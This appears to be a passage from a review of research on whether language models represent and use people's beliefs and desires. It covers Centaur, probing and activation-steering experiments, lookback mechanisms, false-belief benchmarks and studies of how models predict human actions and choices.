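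For people whose choices it hadn't seen, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and Llama without the extra training gave 56 per cent. Existing psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of task, gave 57 per cent on the experiments where the researchers had one to test. Centaur beat them in all but one of these experiments. We calculated these percentages from the researchers' measure, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each actual choice.

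It also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training data.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law school entrance test | 19% | 15% | none |

Here the model without built-in assumptions about people transferred better, unlike in the driving study. One reason may be that Centaur learned from many kinds of experiments, while each psychological model was built for one kind. Another may be that Centaur started with everything Llama had learned from text. Llama was almost as accurate as the specialised models before training on any transcripts, so much of Centaur's success may come from what people have written about one another.

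The "familiar task" in the table has two steps. A participant first chooses one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but three times in ten it goes to the other one. On the planet, the participant chooses between two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that drifts over time. Suppose the first ship flies to the second ship's planet and the participant gets treasure there. Someone who plans will now switch to the second ship, because it usually goes to that planet, while someone who simply repeats choices that led to treasure will choose the first ship again.

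The intentional stance predicts the planner well, while a simple rule about habits is enough to predict the other person. Real participants include both extremes and many people in between. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game by itself, its runs covered the same range, so it had evidently learned both patterns. It could have done so by modelling some participants as planners, or by learning which sequences of choices are typical.

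### What Centaur's critics tested

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur's accuracy as evidence that it works like a human mind. They find its accuracy unsurprising because it was trained to match human choices. Many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, just as aeroplanes and birds fly in different ways. Binz and colleagues had also found that Centaur's activations predicted the brain activity of people playing the two-step game better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that such a similarity could arise just because the model and the people faced the same task.

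They listed what a system would need to play the two-step game as people do. It should learn a little from each reward, plan using knowledge of where the ships go, and have a memory that keeps recent events but holds only a few items. They judged that Centaur met only the requirement to keep recent events in memory. Their evidence that it doesn't plan was that its design includes no explicit mechanism for planning. This is weak evidence, because training can produce mechanisms that nobody designed, such as the trigonometry used by the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock.

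Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other language models could match Centaur's score on this game without being trained on human choices. They gave five general-purpose models a file about the game's rewards and asked them to predict 300 human decisions. The models' scores ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. Centaur scored 0.51, the specialised psychological model scored 0.61, and guessing scores 0.69.

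The critics acknowledge that the scores aren't strictly comparable. Centaur's came from the exact probabilities it gave to each choice. For the other models, the researchers asked for each prediction 150 times and counted how often it matched the person's choice. They also used a setting intended to make a model give its most likely answer every time, so the counts may be a poor measure of the probabilities it gave to each choice.

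The file had included information about rewards on the current trial, which participants don't have when they choose. When the researchers removed it, the scores of the two models they report rose to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing. The general-purpose models therefore seem to have depended on this information, and the experiment gives little reason to think that they could replace Centaur.

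The critics' main point doesn't depend on that experiment, and they are right that accurate predictions don't show how a model makes them. But Centaur could model people as having beliefs and desires without thinking like a person itself. For example, it could lack a human kind of memory and still keep track of what a participant wants and expects.

Researchers could test this with the two-step game. If Centaur has an internal record of which planet a participant thinks each ship usually visits, they could try to change only that record, just after a rare flight by the first ship has led to treasure on the second planet. The changed record would represent the participant as believing that the first ship usually goes there. If the participant is a planner, Centaur should then predict that they will choose the first ship again instead of switching. Its prediction for someone who always repeats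 a choice that led to treasure should stay the same.

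## How language models represent what characters believe and want

The proposed test of Centaur would change only the model's record of one belief. Researchers have run similar experiments on other language models, using short stories in which a character may miss something important.

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each word it reads and revises that list in a series of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers can train a probe on one of these lists or on the output of a single head. They can then test whether the model uses what the probe finds by steering, which pushes the numbers in a chosen direction, or by a swap, which replaces them with the numbers the model computed while reading a different story.

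### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from a test called BigToM. In one of them, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the jug contains and gave the story and statement to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They then trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true in the story and the other to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

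| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement about the jug | True in the story? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe on the best head correctly classified the statement as true or false 97.8 per cent of the time. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the best was right 78.3 per cent of the time. A probe that detected only the truth would also score 50 per cent, because Noor's view matches the truth in half of the rows.

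However, the model might represent only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. It would then be like the kitchen network, which kept a record of who was in the room but had no variable for Anna's belief. These probes are linear, which means they take a weighted sum of the model's activations and check whether it passes a threshold. Given only those two facts, a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, so it could score 75 per cent, and the best head scored only slightly higher.

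There is still some reason to think the model had combined the two facts. A probe that gets three rows right is perfect for one kind of story and no better than chance for the other. The probe on the best head did about equally well on both kinds, scoring 81 per cent when the character saw the change and 76 per cent when she didn't.

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to identify which of the four rows a text belonged to. The best probe was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But the two facts are enough to identify the row, so the probe doesn't need any record of what Noor believes.

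A model can keep track of what is true in a story without believing the story. The researchers nonetheless describe the truth in the story as the model's own belief, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also takes the results to show a distinction between self and other. For the intentional stance, it is enough here that the probes distinguish the facts about the jug from Noor's view of it.

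### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues next asked Mistral what the characters believed, while steering the heads that the probes had picked out.

| Direction of steering | Right when the character saw the change | Right when she didn't | Right in both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| From the probe for the character's view | 96% | 30% | 29% |
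| From the four-row probe | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering along the direction that best revealed the character's view did not help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the truth overpowered it. Steering along the direction from the four-row probe doubled the model's accuracy on false beliefs. But that probe could rely on whether Noor saw the swap, so steering may have changed the model's answer about her belief only indirectly, by changing its record of what she saw.

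The researchers repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-7B, another small model. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but its accuracy on true ones fell from 73 to 63 per cent. The share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The model had mostly become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were.

Steering also had some effect on predictions of action. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral along the direction they had found using questions about belief, its accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30 to 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a random direction. Steering towards the four-row direction hardly affected Mistral's score on a general-knowledge test.

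### Fragile records of other people's views

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used similar probes on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, probes could tell whether a statement was true in the story 95 per cent of the time. They were less accurate about what the character believed, reaching about 60 per cent for Pythia-12B and 80 per cent for Llama-2-13B. When the researchers shuffled the labels, probes scored no better than chance, so their accuracy didn't come just from being powerful enough to fit any set of labels.

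Further training as a chat assistant made probes much more accurate on the smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points on Llama-2-7B, but it added little for the 70-billion-parameter version. A small model trained only to predict text may therefore carry much less information about characters' beliefs than its chat version does, while a large one may already carry most of it.

The researchers then varied the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter to a careful reader, adding either ten random word fragments or a second statement from an unrelated story. Probes for the truth stayed around 95 per cent accurate or higher. Probes for the character's belief became less accurate, and the unrelated statement reduced their accuracy in every model. The researchers expected that specifying that the question was about the end of the story would make these probes more accurate, but it didn't. The only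 change that helped was stating what the character had believed at the start. In a false-belief story she still believes this at the end, so the text then contains the answer.

Bortoletto and colleagues could also improve the models' answers by steering. They took the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers about beliefs, and added this direction to its activations while it answered new questions. This raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 47 to 91 per cent. They interpret the direction as taking another agent's perspective. But it also raised accuracy from 84 to 97 per cent on questions about characters who had seen everything, which require no change of perspective, so part of its effect may be to favour correct answers in general. On questions about what the character would do, the share of stories with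 both versions right rose only from 38 to 54 per cent.

### Bob, Carla and the lookbacks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced step by step how a model gets from a story to an answer, which neither the probes nor the steering show. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of the very simple stories they wrote, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. They told the model in the prompt that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe, and that the right answer is "unknown" when a character has no belief. The model answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly when neither character could see the other, and 92 per cent when the story specified who could see whom.

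Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a piece of information. It puts one beside other information that may be needed later, and the other at the place in the text where the need arises. When the copies match, attention heads retrieve whatever lies beside the first copy, much as a cloakroom attendant matches the two halves of a numbered ticket to find the right coat.

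Suppose the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" On their account, the model answers as follows:

1. It gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first of their kinds, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second.
2. It copies the labels of the character and container to the word for the drink. At "coffee", it now holds "second character, second container, second drink".
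3. When it reaches the question, it copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the last position in the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
4. Those labels match the ones at "coffee", so it fetches the third label stored there, "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. It uses "second drink" to find the word with that label, and fetches "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

If the question had been about Bob and the cup, the model would have searched for the labels "first character, second container". Neither drink has that pair of labels, so the model would have answered "unknown".

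### Swapping one step at a time

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran swap experiments on 80 pairs of stories at a time. In one experiment, the second story reverses the order of events and changes the drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The question is again what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "tea", which is now the first drink in the story.

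The researchers took the model's activations at the final colon in the second story and inserted them at the same point in the first, one layer at a time. After layer 56, this made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. By then the activations contained the word itself. When they made the swap between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

Carla doesn't believe that the cup contains beer in either story. But the account predicts the answer "beer", because in those layers the model holds only the label "first drink", which refers to beer in the first story. A model that had already retrieved the word "tea" would have answered "tea", and one that hadn't yet identified which drink to retrieve would still have answered "coffee". This result is much better evidence than a successful probe could provide, because the account correctly predicted an answer that would otherwise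 be very surprising.

They got the same result when they swapped only part of the activations. If h₁ is the list of numbers from the first story and h₂ the list from the second, the new list is

P h₂ + (I − P) h₁,

where P keeps only the directions thought to carry the label and I leaves a list unchanged. For example, if the lists were (3, 1) and (5, 4), and the label was in the second number, the new list would be (3, 4). The rest of what the model had computed at the colon stayed as it was.

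To test the earlier steps, the researchers also ran the model on the story with its two sentences in reverse order, so that "beer" and "coffee" received each other's labels. They then copied the activations for each drink into the model's run on the original story. This swapped the labels without changing the words, and in layers 33 to 38 it made the model answer with the other drink.

They also swapped the labels at the characters and containers. Doing this in layers 20 to 34 changed the answer, but only if they stopped the new labels from reaching the drinks. Otherwise, both copies of the labels changed together and still matched.

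A third lookback deals with what the characters see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer to what he believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues took activations from a version where Bob could see Carla and inserted them into a version where he couldn't.

| Activations replaced | Layers where this changed the answer |
|---|---|
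| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing both places had an effect, but changing either alone did not. We would expect this if the model was matching a label in one place with its copy in the other during those layers. Prakash and colleagues think the model fetches the label of the character whom Bob observed, which would let it find Carla's drink for him, but stories with only two characters can't show whether this is right.

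The same method worked in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when no character saw another, but none answered reliably when the story specified who saw whom.

All of these models had received further training to follow instructions. Without that training, Qwen2.5-14B answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly when the characters couldn't see each other, but only 43 per cent when the story described who could see whom. With it, the model scored 96 and 91 per cent. The version without the training may have been worse at tracking who knew what, or just worse at following the rules in the prompt.

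### A record of beliefs, or of who goes with what?

The swaps show that the model follows a definite procedure, but the procedure may have little to do with belief. If we asked what Carla had poured into the cup, the same labels would lead the model to answer "coffee". Researchers had already found such labels in models tracking ordinary objects and their properties. The characters in these stories are also never wrong, because each fills one container and nobody changes its contents. A character either knows what is inside a container or has no idea, and the prompt gives the model the rule for who knows what.

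Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks, at similar layers, when Llama-3-70B answered questions about the BigToM stories, which include false beliefs. But the model encoded the labels along different directions for these stories. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave several open models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then had them complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. They looked for the smallest set of directions that controlled each answer.

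The researchers found what they call a value slot at the words for the colours. The directions that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief also controlled its answer about the real colour, with about 87 to 95 per cent as much effect. The model therefore stores a colour in much the same format whether it is the real colour or the one somebody believes is real.

At the end of the question, they found a second set of directions, called the router, that determines whose view of the colour the model reports. They copied these directions from a text about another object, which somebody believed to be a third colour, such as green. A model that would have answered "red" now answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and it never answered "green". The copied directions made the model report what the character believed, but they did not contain any particular belief.

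These experiments also show how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the word for a colour perfectly classified whether the text presented that colour as a belief or as a fact. But the model made this distinction in the router, not in the directions that controlled the answer at the colour word. From the probe alone, the researchers might have wrongly concluded that the model distinguished belief from fact at that word.

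In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) replaced "Anna believes" with phrases such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "if things were different". Directions that controlled one kind of text also controlled the others, which suggests that the mechanism is even more general. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the kind of text the directions were trained for, their effect on the other kinds was 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 in three small models. Belief was no more separate from the other kinds than they were from one another. So a model may handle "Anna thinks the cup is blue" in much the same way as "in the painting, the cup is blue".

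That is the best argument that these models have a general system for retrieving who or what goes with what, to which they add a rule about who saw what. But a record can be about beliefs without having its own format. A spreadsheet stores ages and heights in the same way, and a number in it counts as an age because of the calculations that use it. The experiments on belief and reality found separate routers for the two. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy about characters' beliefs fell from 96 per cent to zero. Removing the reality router left those answers almost unchanged. So for these texts, the model can vary its answer about a character's belief independently of its answer about the facts, which is most of what we required of a variable.

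A model that follows a rule about who saw what may still be attributing beliefs. If it links Bob to the fact about the cup because he watched Carla fill it, it is applying a crude version of Dennett's rule that people believe what they were in a position to learn.

Models don't need a prompt to give them the rule. Steele and colleagues used texts like "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is". When they switched which painter Carol saw, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with no further training as an assistant changed its answer 99 per cent of the time. The directions that controlled these inferred beliefs also largely controlled beliefs that the text stated outright. That might suggest the model uses a single variable for both kinds of belief, but those directions also hold real colours, so the result may only show that the model stores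 all colours alike. The model could also answer correctly by giving the colour used by whoever's name follows "sees".

Some components may be more specialised. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that the Pythia models have separate attention heads for what it calls personal belief and attributed belief, and that disabling these heads confirmed their roles. The heads formed gradually as Pythia-1B learned to predict text, and the corresponding abilities changed with them. If this finding is correct, training for prediction can produce components specialised for belief, even if they draw on a shared store.

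On balance, the results suggest that language models represent beliefs with a general system rather than a separate one for minds. This is compatible with Steiner's hypothesis. A language model needs some way to distinguish a painting from the flower it depicts, and yesterday from today. It can use the same system to represent what people believe with little added complexity, so pressure towards simplicity is less likely to eliminate its representations of beliefs.

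It would help to know whether researchers can change one character's belief without changing another's. For each swap with Bob and Carla, researchers scored the answer to only one question. Swapping the label for the needed drink, for example, changes the model's next words, but not necessarily its record of what Carla believes. A better test would edit that record, then ask the model about both characters' beliefs and what each will do next.

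One result from the companion paper suggests that the answers might not change together. In its task, blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, editing one set of directions always changed the model's answer about the object's colour but never its answer about who would get the object. Editing a different set always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, and the task did not involve anyone's beliefs. Still, the result shows that editing what a model reports may leave its inferences unchanged.

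### Goals, feelings and the person typing

The stories in BigToM give each character a desire as well as a belief. In one, Noor wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. Zhu and colleagues didn't train probes for desires, but they measured which words most affected the directions they had used for steering. These included words about what the character wanted, her first action, the change she might have missed and whether she noticed it. The model may connect Noor's desires with her beliefs, or it may be responding only to the words "oat milk", which appear in the sentence about her desire and name what she may wrongly think is in the jug.

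The shared slot could presumably hold desires too. Steele and colleagues tested nine kinds of context, including beliefs, dreams and reported speech, but not wishes. Given "Anna wants the cup to be blue", a model might store "blue" there, as it does for a belief or a painting, and then use it to answer questions about what she wants.

Suppose Anna wants either a blue cup or a red one, and thinks the cup in the kitchen is either blue or red. To predict what she does, a language model would have to combine what she wants with what she believes.

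| | She thinks the kitchen cup is blue | She thinks it is red |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a blue cup | Goes to the kitchen | Looks elsewhere |
| She wants a red cup | Looks elsewhere | Goes to the kitchen |

Predicting where she goes requires knowing both what she wants and what colour she thinks the kitchen cup is. If researchers could switch only the model's record of what she wants, its forecast should change in every case, but its answer about what colour she thinks the cup is should stay the same. Switching only the record of her belief should also change the forecast, but not the model's answer about what she wants.

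The neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable passed part of a similar test for feelings, because fixing its value changed what the network wrote. But it represented the writer's attitude, not that of someone the writer was describing. This difference matters for chatbots because the user is a writer too. Bob and Carla have names that a model can label, and sentences that describe what they did and saw. A user who asks for the quickest way to the airport may never mention that she is late and worried about missing her flight. A lookback can't retrieve a goal that she hasn't written down, so the model would first have to infer it from what she asks and how she asks it.

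## Whether language models use beliefs when they predict what people do

A model that can report what Carla believes about the cup may still not use that belief to predict what she will do. Researchers have compared the two abilities by asking models what a character thinks and, separately, what the character will do.

### Where John thinks it is and where he will look

Many of these experiments use false-belief tasks like the story about Sally. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box. We can then ask where John thinks the cat is, or where he will look for it.

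The answer to both questions is the basket, but they test different things. As with Anna and the milk, a model could answer the first question just from how writers use the word "thinks". The second question, about where John will look, doesn't mention his thoughts, so a model taking the intentional stance has to bring in his belief unprompted and combine it with his desire to find the cat.

A model could still answer correctly without tracking beliefs, because people usually look for things where they left them. A good test therefore also needs stories in which John watches Mark move the cat to the box. John should then look there, and a model that assumes he will look where he left the cat will be wrong.

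### Forty-one models and 613 people

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports a test of this kind on 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test used 12 stories with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. The versions differed in whether David was there when Marta moved the wine, whether the last sentence was about where he "thinks" the wine is or where he "looks for" it, and which place the story mentioned first.

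For each passage, the researchers calculated

log [P(garage) / P(fridge)],

where P is the probability that the model gave to each ending. A model that keeps track of what David knows should produce a higher number when he was out than when he was watching. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably did so. On average, the models favoured the right place 56.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best, from the OLMo 2 family, reached 74.5 per cent. The 613 people, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

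Larger models did better, gaining about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The researchers also tested seven bigger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven responded to what David knew, but the best was right only 73.4 per cent of the time.

They then asked whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For every model, knowing whether David had seen the move still helped a great deal in predicting what people would say, even when we already knew the model's probabilities for the passage. The patterns these models had learned from text therefore explain at most part of what people do.

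Both models and people were also more likely to name the original place after "thinks" than after "looks for". For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of this answer by about 2.8, near the middle of the models' range. The researchers suggest that saying someone "thinks" something hints that it may be false. A model could learn this from how writers use the word, but it has to follow the events to work out what David knows.

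### Small changes to familiar stories

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could pass false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability as the word for what she believes is inside. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the bag contains chocolate.

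| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In some of Ullman's tests, GPT-3.5 made worse mistakes about what people thought than about what they would do. Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but the model gave a 99 per cent probability that he thought it was in the basket, and only 54 per cent that he would look for it there. In the transparent bag test, the model favoured popcorn when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found. Words such as "thinks" may have made the model more likely to attribute a false belief here too.

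Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine can multiply 5 by 5 and 3 by 7 but not 213 by 261, it has probably memorised some answers instead of learning to multiply. This is a good argument against crediting GPT-3.5 with a general method. But, as Ullman acknowledges, a model could have a sound method for reasoning about beliefs and still misread the scene.

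Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, made similar changes to a larger set of stories. GPT-4 was right 97.5 per cent of the time on the original stories in which someone moves an object, but never when the containers were transparent or the object sat on top of them in plain view. An older OpenAI model had scored 67 and 71 per cent on these two changes. GPT-4 seems to have learned the familiar story so well that it gave the usual ending even when the details no longer fitted. Shapira and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention that someone believes something obvious, so models learn to predict a surprise.

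In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time to find out why models get it wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. If a model doesn't infer that Sam has seen the popcorn, its answer that she believes the label is reasonable. But this can't explain the mistake about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

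Later models have overcome most of these problems. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. They tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude. On five of the changes, Claude got full marks when it reasoned first and 70 per cent when it didn't. GPT-5 got 85 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 got 90.

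The two remaining changes were the ones GPT-4 had failed. GPT-5 got half marks when the containers were transparent, but every other score on these two changes was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is at school. Claude's reasoning described this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It didn't take into account that he could see the flower when he came in. But Adu expects the flower to be on the chest and might well start towards the chest before noticing the flower elsewhere, so this answer isn't clearly wrong about what he would do first.

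De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding answers they could already sometimes reach, but doesn't give them a new way to think about minds. Even so, the results weaken the claim that models pass these tests only by memorising stories, because a model that had learned only that people in such stories are mistaken wouldn't recognise that Sam knows what she put in her own bag.

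*OmniToM* (2026), which tests how well models describe characters' beliefs, also shows a large difference between small and large models. On one of its measures, Llama-3.1 8B scored 55 on false-belief stories, GPT-5 scored 89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96. These scores measure how well a model states beliefs, so they don't show that it will use those beliefs to predict what people do.

### Mouldy crisps

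*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what she sees or thinks. The models had to answer three separate questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

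| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4o scored far lower when judging actions, so it was making a consistent mistake. It usually treated people as unreasonable for not acting on facts they had no way of knowing.

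The scores for what characters know may be too high. In every story the character is unaware of the problem, so a model could get full marks by always answering "no". One of the smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 92 per cent on this question, while a version three times its size scored 62 per cent. It seems unlikely that the smaller model understood people better, and it scored only 22 per cent at predicting actions. Always answering "no" is a less plausible explanation for the scores of GPT-4o or GPT-5, which do well on other tests of belief.

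The test of action has a similar weakness. Most people who carry crisps to a till pay for them, so a model could correctly predict that Mary will pay without using any information about what she knows. The models that failed didn't even rely on this pattern. The mention of mould apparently influenced their predictions more than anything else, perhaps because writers rarely mention mould unless somebody is going to find it.

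Gu and colleagues tried several ways of improving the models' predictions. Telling models to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy at predicting actions from 50 to 63 per cent, but it could still reason at length and overlook what a character knew. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o didn't work out that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake. It reasoned that offering to help would put the neighbour at risk, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

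Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew worked much better. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting actions rose from 50 to 83 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67 to 97 per cent. Claude's accuracy at judging actions rose from 25 to 84 per cent, though GPT-4o's reached only 42. These models could therefore use a character's ignorance to predict her actions, but often didn't until they were reminded of it.

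In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether small models lack the ability to predict actions from beliefs or have it and fail to use it. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99 per cent of questions about what characters knew and 29 per cent of questions about what they would do. A reminder raised its accuracy on actions to 63 per cent. Adding a few steps of training on a related question and its answer, just before each test, raised it to 70 per cent.

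Much of the gap therefore disappeared with help, though some of the help may have taught the model something new. One kind of help, showing the model a related question and its answer in the prompt, raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 66 per cent but lowered its accuracy at judging them from 26 to 14 per cent. Identifying a mental state also isn't always easier than reasoning about it. On another set of stories, about mental states that change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the states.

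*DialToM* (2026) also found a gap in newer models. It tested how well 14 models could identify people's mental states in a conversation and how well they could forecast the way it would continue. The models were significantly better at identifying mental states than at forecasting in all three kinds of conversation. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the smallest gaps and DeepSeek V3 had the largest. Forecasting a conversation requires more than knowing what the speakers have in mind, so even a predictor that always used beliefs might show some gap.

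Some models can do better than people when a task is explicitly about changing someone's beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and carry out actions, rather than use conversation, to give someone a particular belief. On tasks involving false beliefs, the reported differences imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 per cent. GPT-5 could evidently work with beliefs when the task required it, yet it correctly predicted what people like Mary would do only 64 per cent of the time.

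### From fruit to films

A model that predicts people from their beliefs and desires should do so in much the same way whatever the topic. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this with two settings that have the same structure.

In one, Jason stands beside a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both, but he can't see inside, so he has to rely on his beliefs. He likes at least one of the fruits. Nine combinations of beliefs about the containers and three of likes and dislikes make 27 cases. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he does. This is true in 4 of the 27 cases, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85 per cent of the time.

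GPT-4o did better than that. A formula combining beliefs, desires and the effort of walking fitted its predictions more closely than any formula that left one of these out. The researchers then replaced the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruits with action and romance. The full formula again fitted best, but less closely than before, and the second-best formula left out beliefs.

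Every case about fruit had an exact counterpart about films, so a single method should have given matching predictions for the two. The correlation between the predictions was only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer Jason's beliefs and desires from his choice, its conclusions about beliefs matched fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly matched (0.18).

Muchovej and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's predictions were often inconsistent with its explanations. If it infers from Jason's choice of film that he likes action, it should predict the same choice when the prompt says that he likes action, but it frequently didn't. This is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't use a single model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. However, they tested a version from May 2024. A perfect match may also be too much to expect, because walking 50 steps is much less trouble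 than waiting an hour and a half.

### Do language models overrate people's rationality?

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how models expect people to choose between gambles. They took 9,831 problems from the collection of human choices that Bourgin and colleagues had used to train networks. For each problem, they compared a model's predictions with people's choices and with the gamble that paid more on average.

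| | Correlation with the gamble that pays more on average | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it nearly always predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. People do this much less consistently. Even so, the assumption improved its predictions, which matched people's choices more closely than when it answered immediately. When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately, it seemed to ignore the probabilities of winning in some problems.

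"Rational" here means choosing the option that pays the most on average. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 60 per cent chance of $10 counts as less rational, because the gamble pays $6 on average. But if the second $5 matters less to her than the first, she may be choosing what is best for her. So GPT-4o's mistake may have been partly about what people want, and not only about how well they pursue it.

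Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from people's choices to their preferences. Suppose someone takes a bag with one red sweet and leaves a bag with a blue one and a green one. This is stronger evidence that they like red sweets than if they had left only a blue one. People in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one sweet, and their rankings were almost perfectly rational. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, people's rankings were less rational, and GPT-4o's were closer to people's than to those of the best rational model.

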